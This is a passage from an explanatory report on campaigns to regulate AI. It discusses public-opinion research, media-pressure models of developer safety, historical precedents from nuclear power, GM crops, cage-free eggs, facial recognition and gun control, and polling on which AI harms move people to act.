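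Culpepper's cases were about corporate control, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. How a developer should document its safety tests seems likely to stay a quiet issue, while a data centre's effect on local electricity bills is more likely to become a noisy one. If Culpepper is right, campaigners can change a political outcome without changing anyone's mind, by getting people who already agree with them to care more. The difficulty is keeping their attention long enough, because officials often write the detailed rules after a law has passed, when lobbyists are still following the issue but most voters are not.

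Outsiders can also put pressure on politicians through businesses. The historian Kevin Young notes that the Kennedy administration expected civil rights legislation to cost the Democrats votes, which gave it an electoral reason to do nothing. But black organisers boycotted and disrupted white-owned businesses in southern cities, and in Martin Luther King's words, "the political power structure listens to the economic power structure." Campaigners can use this route to press a politician whose own voters oppose them.

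The best-known evidence on whether public opinion alone moves politicians is discouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people with incomes at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

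The views of average citizens seemed to predict policy when considered alone. But once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the estimated influence of average citizens was close to zero and not statistically significant. Affluent people and interest groups both had substantial influence. The system also favoured the status quo. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

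Critics have questioned how much this study shows. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views influence policy. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that the two groups' views are so close that policy would largely match what middle-income Americans want even if politicians followed only the affluent. Omar Bashir (2015) tested the statistical method on simulated data and found that it tended to underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also noted that the original model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

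Gilens and Page anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but say that this is not influence if it happens only because richer people want the same policies. The criticisms still make "close to zero" too strong a conclusion. Campaigners may find more use in the study's finding that interest groups with a mass membership had a measurable influence on policy, although that of business groups was nearly twice as large. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that favourable polls alone will produce AI laws, but it doesn't show that organising is futile.

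### Can the media act as a "soft regulator"?

News coverage can draw public attention to an issue, and it can also affect a company directly by warning off its customers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to test whether such warnings could make developers act more safely without any government regulation.

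The model has developers, who make safe or unsafe products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable media investigate, so users have to pay for them, and they judge a developer correctly with probability q. Unreliable media are free but no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, developers and users copy whichever strategies earn the most.

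In the payoff table below, b is what a developer gains when someone adopts its product and c is the extra cost of making the product safe. A user gains u from a safe product, loses d from an unsafe one and pays i for reliable news.

| User's strategy | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets | User gets if product is safe | User gets if product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | −c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
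| Always adopt | b − c | b | u | −d |
| Follow unreliable media | 0.5b − c | 0.5b | 0.5u | −0.5d |
| Follow reliable media | qb − c | (1 − q)b | qu − i | −(1 − q)d − i |

Only users who follow reliable media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. If s is the share of users who do so, the payoffs imply that safety is more profitable when:

s × (2q − 1) × b > c

For example, with b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and media that are right 90% of the time, more than 62.5% of users must follow reliable media before safety pays. If safety costs half as much, the figure falls to about 31%. If the media are right only half the time, safety never pays, however many people follow them. In the model, coverage makes no difference unless enough users act on it, which may help explain the AI lab employee's impression that critical headlines had not hurt revenue.

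In the simulations, reliable media often led developers to make safe products, but the improvement tended to come and go. When most products are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then profit from their trust, which makes reliable news worth paying for again. The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one example, a population went through these cycles when 50% of developers were safe at the start, but ended with only unsafe developers and no users when 45% were. Across more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended in this kind of collapse. In a second set of simulations, where developers and users occasionally tried a new strategy at random, populations escaped it.

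In the model, media pressure failed when safety or reliable news cost too much, or when reporting was too inaccurate. The model leaves out biased media and people who follow several sources. Its most serious limitation is the assumption that unsafe products harm only their users. It can represent a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not harm to people who never chose to use AI and who, in Hirschman's terms, cannot exit.

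The model also assumes that somebody will do the investigating. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, drop this assumption. They add regulators and treat commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders, as players with interests of their own. A commentator can pay to investigate or save the money and guess. Investigating is worthwhile when:

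share of users who follow commentators × chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose everyone follows commentators, guesses are wrong half the time and a commentator loses 1 unit of reputation for a mistake. If an investigation costs 5 units, being right must earn a commentator more than 9 units for investigating to be better than guessing. That is over twice what a user gains from a safe product in the model. If an investigation costs 0.5 units, any reputational gain is enough. Accurate reporting collapsed in the simulations when commentators gained little by being right and lost little by being wrong. This suggests that developers could weaken media pressure just by making themselves harder to investigate.

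When commentators reported accurately on developers, they became safer even without effective regulation. Regulators then had little reason to spend money on their own checks, so nobody would be ready to step in if the reporting got worse. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, effective regulation was still needed.

Neither model uses data on how developers respond to coverage, so they show what could happen under certain assumptions rather than how often it does. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention some real cases. Google improved its AI search summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza. The news site Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI, and OpenAI then dropped them. In both cases, the company could fix the problem without delaying an AI model or giving up much revenue.

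### Looking better without being better

Pressure on a company's reputation gives it a reason to make changes that the public can see. If both of Luders's costs are high, the target has a particular incentive to offer a small concession that reduces the pressure. The Northern Irish reforms of 1968 reduced it for a while. The government had not granted the civil rights movement's main demand, but the more moderate groups called a truce. A student group planned another march, and the movement split.

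Tyler Johnston's warning about cosmetic change came from his criticism of a specific AI campaign in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. The campaign's advertisements called developers' safety policies inadequate and quoted AI leaders on the possibility of catastrophe. Johnston feared that executives would learn to stop talking about the danger, and that companies would stop publishing imperfect policies if doing so brought more criticism than publishing nothing. One commenter replied that the public deserved to know that these leaders were building something they thought might be catastrophic. Another doubted that the leaders would go quiet, because they would then lose their influence over the debate.

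Johnston's solution is to praise companies for real but incomplete progress and save the harshest criticism for those that do less. When the restaurant chain Popeyes committed to improving chicken welfare, the charity Mercy For Animals publicly commended it, though he doubts anyone there thought Popeyes had solved the problem. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a "scam" made that reform harder to win.

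Praise works only if campaigners can tell who deserves it. Baron and Diermeier point out that rewarding a company may cost more than harming it, because a seal of approval can require continuous monitoring. In their model, the more expensive rewards are, the more a campaign relies on harm. Campaigners should therefore be able to keep their side of a bargain more cheaply when their demands are easy to check.

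A demand for openness can be hard to check. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. A developer could satisfy a demand for a safety report by publishing hundreds of pages from which outsiders learn almost nothing. A better demand would require the report to appear before the model's release, name the tests and who ran them, and state what result would have stopped the release.

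It was easy to check whether Coca-Cola had met Greenpeace's demand, because the demand named the gases and the company gave a date for its promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Johnston founded, similarly keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies. The record can show that a company has weakened a promise, but not whether it is keeping one.

Even a specific demand that a company fully meets may not be worth winning. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the sea. Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30%, and it gave in. It was easy to see that Shell had kept its word, but much less clear whether this helped the sea. An article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have had minimal environmental effects. Greenpeace had claimed that there were 5,000 tons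 of oil sludge on board, compared with Shell's figure of about 100, and later apologised for the error.

AI campaigners face a harder version of this problem, because the most important changes may be the least visible. If a developer agreed to delay a model for three months, anyone could see whether it had been released, but outsiders might not know if the developer was training it further and using it internally. To find out, campaigners would need inspectors with a legal right to look, or employees willing to tell them.

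## What do earlier campaigns over technology and industry show?

Campaigns against AI are too recent to show whether their gains will last, but campaigns over nuclear power, genetically modified crops, caged hens and police facial recognition have gone on long enough to check. AI campaigners cite these as precedents. In each case opponents got at least part of what they wanted, though it is harder to tell how much of that their campaigns caused.

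### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted electricity companies to stop building reactors and, in some countries, to close existing ones. In the US, they relied mainly on delay. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes how public hearings and competing local and national authorities gave determined opponents many chances to obstruct. Delay was expensive because a company pays for years of construction, with interest building up, before it sells any electricity.

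Campaigns against nuclear plants had different results at different sites. In 1958, the utility PG&E announced a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. A coalition that included ranchers, students, musicians and a marine biologist fought the plan until the company cancelled it in 1964. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, opponents organised large protests and won plenty of news coverage, but the plant began operating in 1990. California's Diablo Canyon plant opened about a decade late, as Benson notes in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2019).

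Companies cancelled about half of the reactors they had proposed across the country. The *New York Times* reported 341 anti-nuclear protests between 1960 and 1995, but the industry also had other problems. By 1983, companies had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* attributes these delays and cancellations to weak forecasts of electricity demand, trouble raising money, competition from coal, public opposition and an accident.

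In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and stopped the industry's growth. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and new orders were already falling. The accident probably ended many struggling projects in an industry that was already in trouble.

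Protest and cost are difficult to separate because protest can raise costs. Benson tested for this effect by comparing American nuclear and coal plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, when many environmentalists opposed nuclear power but tolerated coal. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. If those states had been expensive places to build in general, coal plants should have cost more there too. This is decent evidence that local politics raised the cost of building nuclear plants, though Benson had no direct measure of protest, and those states might have regulated reactors strictly even without protest.

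Institutions also mattered. France and Japan, which had centralised licensing, kept building reactors while American companies were cancelling theirs. US federal law reserved decisions about nuclear safety for the national government, which might have stopped states from acting. In the 1970s, California's legislators instead banned new plants on economic grounds, citing the unknown cost of storing spent fuel.

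The worldwide slowdown lasted for decades. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 working reactors in 1989 and only 443 in 2019. Germany closed its last three in 2023. More recently, governments have been changing course:

- Switzerland had lifted its ban on new plants by August 2026, according to Power Technology's *Switzerland faces critical energy crossroads* (2026).
- Belgium has stopped dismantling its reactors and wants to take them over from their operator, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports.
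- Taiwanese voters chose in November 2026 to abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, a year after the island's last working plant stopped, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026).

It is unclear whether the slowdown did any good. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. That figure depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, and the early cancellations suggest that the number may be lower than the industry hoped.

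### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners wanted to keep genetically modified (GM) ingredients out of shops and GM plants out of fields. They could threaten supermarkets' reputations and press the European Union to withhold the approval that every GM crop needed. American GM soybeans began arriving in 1996, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth pressed shops to refuse them. In 1998 the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and most of its large competitors soon did the same. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. It then required a label on any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM.

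These decisions affected farmers in countries where few people had protested. A supermarket that promised GM-free food needed proof from its suppliers, who needed proof from grain traders, who had to keep GM and ordinary crops apart from the farm onward. Import rules had a similar effect. A shipment containing a variety the EU had not approved could lose its buyer, so exporters had a reason not to grow that variety at all. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, shelved its GM wheat in 2004 after buyers in Europe and Japan warned they would refuse it. In 2002, Zambia turned down GM maize during a food shortage, partly out of fear for its exports to Europe. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg blames European attitudes for keeping a useful technology from African farmers.

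The effect was weaker where shoppers couldn't see the crop. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy, and EU law requires no label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Farmers in the US, Brazil and Argentina kept planting GM crops on a huge scale. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU's long delay had broken trade rules. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban cultivation in their own territory, and more than half have done so in all or part of it. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

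Campaigners were also lucky in their timing. In March 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef. By the time officials said a few months later that GM soy was safe, many people had stopped trusting them. The early GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers nothing obvious, so supermarkets lost little by removing them. The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro compared the British and American campaigns in *Targeting Capital* (2009) and attributed much of the difference to the structure of the food industry. A few British chains sold a lot of food under their own names and competed for shoppers' trust, so losing that trust would have hurt them more than it would have hurt American food companies.

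### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, and threatened the brands of those that refused. Sarfas (2025) reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that more than 2,750 companies have made this pledge, and that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024.

The latest tracking shows a lower rate. More than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, which draws on a campaigners' database, reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier. They had fulfilled 93% of those with a 2024 deadline, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 must have been well below 64%. A reader of Betts's announcement of the 92% figure also pointed out that it counts companies, not hens. If the companies that buy the most eggs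 are the slowest, the figure overstates progress.

Companies have kept their promises mostly where campaigners and laws are strongest. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), Unilever's own figures show that all the eggs it uses in Europe and North America are cage-free, but only 7% were in Asia and Oceania in 2023; the company has said it will drop its worldwide target. Caged production can also move abroad. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) finds that caged hens lay roughly 90% of the eggs the EU imports, whether in shell or processed. The value of those imports rose from around €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025.

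Still, the share of American laying hens that are cage-free has risen from about 6% in 2015 to about 46% now. State laws may explain part of the rise, since ten states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, but the timing of companies' pledges suggests that the campaigns mattered too. According to Faunalytics, a 2018 review by Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, found that many large companies announced pledges just after campaigners had targeted them, and that pledges stopped when the campaigns did.

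Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* offers better evidence. It follows 44 countries over 13 years and accounts for laws and bird flu. Each extra pledge in a country was associated with a 0.035 percentage point rise in the share of hens living cage-free (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, 100 more pledges would add 3.5 points. To check whether growth in cage-free farming was producing the pledges, the researchers also looked at pledges that followed pressure campaigns. This check works only if campaigns affect hens through pledges alone, but they might also change what shoppers buy.

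The same groups have had much less success with chickens raised for meat. Companies had fulfilled only 6% of Better Chicken Commitment pledges due by 2025. Production costs don't obviously explain the gap, since Faunalytics puts the extra cost at 6% to 22% for these chickens and at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs. But chicken is probably a larger part of a restaurant's bill than eggs are, and the commitment has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds, while egg buyers only have to make one easily described change.

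### Police facial recognition

Of the four cases, only facial recognition concerns AI directly. Civil liberties groups asked city councils to ban police from using software that identifies people in photographs and video. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to pass such a ban (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Boston, Portland and several others followed. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, after a summer of protests over the police killing of George Floyd and after its police admitted they had hidden their use of it from the council for years.

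Some of the bans did not last:

| Place | Original rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | The council allowed it again for criminal investigations in July 2022, with restrictions |
| Virginia | Ban on use by local police, 2021 | The state replaced it in July 2022 with rules for permitted use |
| California | Temporary statewide ban covering police body cameras | A bill to make it permanent failed, and the ban expired at the end of 2022 |

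Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes the reversals to rising crime and more lobbying by the companies that make the software. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years, according to Carrier Management (2022), and the police chief told reporters that he needed the technology. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged the council to keep the ban and argued that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime, but the council was not persuaded. A ban had carried little political risk for council members in 2020, but by 2022 they risked being blamed for murders if they kept it.

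Police also found ways around the bans. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. New Orleans later considered letting police scan live video for faces, which EPIC says no major American city had specifically allowed. But EPIC lists six states that ban indiscriminate live scanning, including Virginia, so police there still faced limits after the state replaced its ban with rules.

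### Guns after Parkland

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Surviving students organised marches that drew more than a million people across the US the following month. The students' demands included a federal law requiring a background check on everyone who buys a gun. In one poll that February, 97% of Americans supported such checks, and support stayed above 80% in later years.

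Congress never passed the law. The House of Representatives approved a bill in 2019 and again in 2021, but neither came to a vote in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes out of 100. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but more of them were ready to choose a candidate on that issue alone. A Republican senator who supported the bill risked losing a primary to an opponent of gun control. Voting against it carried little risk, because most people who told pollsters they wanted checks would vote for other reasons.

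The students did get some of what they wanted in Florida. Within a month of the shooting, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and let judges order the removal of guns from dangerous people. In 2022, after another school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress tightened checks on buyers under 21, but it still didn't require checks on every sale. This is discouraging for AI campaigners who point to large majorities in polls, because few AI proposals will have 97% support or a reason to act that is as easy to understand.

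### The problem of forgotten defeats

The campaign for gun control is unusual because its failure is well known. Most failed campaigns are obscure, so people who learn from history tend to overestimate how often campaigns succeed. Suppose 10 out of 100 campaigns succeed, and historians write about eight of the successes and nine of the 90 failures. Someone who reads all 17 histories will think campaigns succeed nearly half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

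Selection also makes tactics look better than they are. If every famous victory involved mass protest, a reader may conclude that mass protest works, even if the forgotten failures involved just as much of it. Researchers can avoid this by starting with a full list of targets and finding out what happened to each. Piazza and Perretti did something close to this for nuclear power, comparing reactors that companies cancelled with reactors they completed to see how those decisions affected later protest. Cancellations led to more anti-nuclear protest nearby, while completions led activists to give up and move on to other causes. So victories leave behind larger and louder movements, which makes the victories easier for historians to notice.

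People also simplify the history of campaigns afterwards. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* says that activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom facial recognition software had misidentified, and forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But police arrested Williams in January 2020, eight months after San Francisco's ban.

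### How similar is AI?

Advanced AI differs from the older cases in ways that matter to campaigners:

| | Pace | Who has to change | Moving elsewhere | Military value | Visibility of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Often a decade or more per plant | Dozens of electricity companies | A plant can't move | High for weapons and submarines, low for power stations | Radiation is invisible, but plants and accidents are not |
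| **GM crops** | Years to develop and approve | A few seed companies and many shops | Easy, as other countries planted them | None | Disputed, though labels showed shoppers what to avoid |
| **Caged eggs** | Years to rebuild farms | Thousands of companies | Easy through imports | None | Obvious on film |
| **Facial recognition** | Months to pass or repeal a ban | City councils and police forces | Police can ask a neighbouring force | High, but city bans don't touch it | Clear in a wrongful arrest |
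| **Advanced AI** | Months between models | A few developers and chip suppliers | Possible wherever there are chips and power | High | Clear for lost jobs, hard to see for future catastrophes |

Because there are few developers, campaigners have fewer companies to persuade, but each company may believe it is competing for control of a whole industry. A restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and knows roughly how much more. A developer that stops training larger models can't put a limit on what it might lose, so the concession cost is far higher than any the egg campaigners had to overcome.

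AI's risks are hard to see, which may be an even bigger obstacle. Waging Nonviolence argues that these risks feel abstract or distant, that many people enjoy using AI, and that no disaster has yet set off a mass movement. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that the people most worried about catastrophic risks have treated AI as a technical problem for experts, while climate and animal campaigners presented their causes as social problems early on. Because some of the harms lie in the future, these experts also get little feedback on whether their strategies work, whereas egg campaigners can measure their progress by counting hens.

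People who think the precedents apply can point to nuclear power. In the 1960s it had government money, military origins and the support of most of the public, and the US aimed for 1,000 plants by 2000. Calling it unstoppable would have sounded sensible. Movements can also grow quickly. Waging Nonviolence cites Greta Thunberg, who protested alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 and soon inspired millions of students to strike over the climate.

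One objection is that AI develops too fast for similar campaigns to work. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges, according to Faunalytics, while ChatGPT has existed for only four years. Opponents of Diablo Canyon could use delay as a tactic because the plant took so long to build, but a developer can release a model before a court or council has scheduled a hearing. A late victory may also achieve less. Germany could close its reactors after decades of protest because a reactor can be switched off, but nobody can recall a model once copies of it are on thousands of private computers.

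How much speed matters depends on what campaigners demand. A city's ban on police use of facial recognition can apply to new versions as easily as old ones, because it covers the use, whatever the model. The precedents therefore look most useful to people who want to stop a hospital, employer or police force from using AI in a particular way. A campaign to halt AI training is closer to the one against nuclear power. Those protesters had help from rising costs, weak demand for electricity and an accident, yet about half of the proposed reactors still opened.

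AI's military value is the difference from earlier cases that supporters of a halt will find hardest to dismiss. American protesters helped stop nuclear power stations, but the US Navy kept building nuclear submarines. Governments that regard advanced AI as a weapon may likewise protect it, however unpopular it becomes.

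## What does the public want from AI, and which messages move people to act?

Most Americans and Britons are uneasy about AI, and large majorities want governments to regulate it. But the campaign for background checks on American gun buyers had even more public support and still lost in Congress. So campaigners also need to know how much people care about AI and what would get them to act.

### Pace, regulation and trust

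*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters who dislike Trump's policy have no obvious alternative.

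Regulation is about as popular. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October poll in which 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator's pollsters usually work for Democrats, but majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation. People most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to do the regulating, though only a government can force companies to let such experts test their models.

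*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) finds that Americans have grown more worried about the pace of AI, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about the environment and education. But people still use AI despite disliking it. Novara Media's *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* cites an earlier Pew survey in which only 16% of American adults thought AI would make society better, at a time when 49% used chatbots.

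King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of adults in Britain deliberately limit how much they use AI, based on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults between 12 and 15 June 2026. The most common reason, which 29% chose, was concern about privacy, security or compliance. The next, at 22%, was a preference for working the way they already did. AI developers may lose business when people cut back, even though neither reason is a protest against them. Members of Generation Z were more likely than millennials and baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Of all adults surveyed, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

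The share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. With samples of around 2,000 people, a four-point change is only slightly larger than chance could produce, so British opinion may not have moved much.

*More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents an April survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, in which 30% of men thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 18% of women.

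### Why polls give different answers

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in another September poll, half of American voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll. The two polls covered different groups, and the answers they offered may also have affected the results. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, so almost nobody skipped the question or said they didn't know. Offering "not sure" as an answer usually lowers the percentages for the other answers.

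People also have different things in mind when they hear the term "AI". The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, found that the public had a poor grasp of what AI is and how it works. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people, run to find a definition for later experiments. Without a definition, a person who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless lorry or a machine that outwits humanity.

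Pollsters who ask about AI regulation often leave out its possible downsides. Gallup included one in October 2025, and 80% of Americans still wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This doesn't necessarily show that they would make sacrifices for regulation, because anyone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would count slower development as a benefit. A question about accepting higher prices, or the possibility that China gets ahead, would be a harder test.

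Other survey questions provide weaker evidence that people want a law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them feel more comfortable with AI, according to Transformer. Someone could give that answer without caring whether parliament passes a law.

Whom pollsters ask can matter as much as how they word the question. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a poll that July. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed.

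### Support without salience

The 70% figure shows support for making the risk of extinction a global priority, but AI may not be salient to many of those supporters. *Effective AI Outreach* recounts another 2023 survey, in which the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life. If the two samples were comparable, at least 42% of people both called the risk a global priority and worried little about AI day to day (70% + 72% − 100%).

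AI was still a minor concern two years later. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the US, UK, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. By October 2026, Navigator found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but they still put inflation and the economy first. If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, lobbyists will keep their advantage while voters focus on other issues.

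Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* is more optimistic about Britain. It draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults to argue that people's views on AI increasingly shape how they vote. If so, AI is already becoming a noisy issue there. But people aren't very good at explaining their own votes, so an election result would be better evidence than what they tell a researcher.

AI has not yet divided voters sharply by party, which gives AI campaigners an advantage that gun control campaigners lacked. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to find out why. They found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. People who know little about an issue may be easier to reach, but they may also adopt their party's position as soon as it has one.

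News can raise public interest in an issue faster than a campaign can. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no search interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

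### Which harms make people want to act?

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested how 11 written arguments about the harms of AI affected people's willingness to act. It ran a randomised controlled trial with 3,467 British adults and registered its plans in advance.

Arguments about environmental damage made people most willing to act and arguments about human extinction least, the lab reports in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). On the lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses (the harm people mention most often without prompting) 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares each argument with the best one, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

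The trial also let participants sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter had done so by the end. That is a lot of signatures for a topic that most people rank below unemployment. But the total alone doesn't show which argument worked best or how many people would have signed without reading anything.

Anger, a sense that the harm is happening now, and concern for other people, especially those for whom participants felt responsible, were associated with action. Fear and anxiety were not. These results don't show that making people angry would lead them to act, because the researchers didn't assign anger at random, and people who were already inclined to act may have been quicker to anger. Outside the lab, researchers studied posts on X that shared 24,785 Change.org petitions. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that outraged language helped the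 posts spread but didn't always lead people to sign.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on the exact ranking. If the lab divided participants evenly among the 11 arguments and a control group, each argument had fewer than 300 readers, enough to separate first from last but perhaps not fifth from sixth. Rankings can also change with the news. While Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was in the news for producing fake nude images, participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety. The lab warned in its funding application on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, that messages which work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. The application also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's donors, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. A replication by researchers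 with other funders would be useful, though none of this makes the finding wrong.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages in the US in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the risk of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 respondents completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each, so they saw every message about three times. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

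Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children second, and extinction lowest. Messages about children were the most consistent, since all three did well, while one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Some groups had different preferences. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, extinction ranked fourth.

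| Harm | UK, March 2026: Social Change Lab's score | US, October 2025: rank among Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | 1st |
| Children | Not tested separately | 2nd |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested separately |
| Extinction | 14 | 6th |

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. The American one tested no environmental messages, so these might have beaten messages about jobs there too. It also measured how compelling people found each message compared with the others on the screen, so one message would rank first even if none of them would get anybody to write to a politician.

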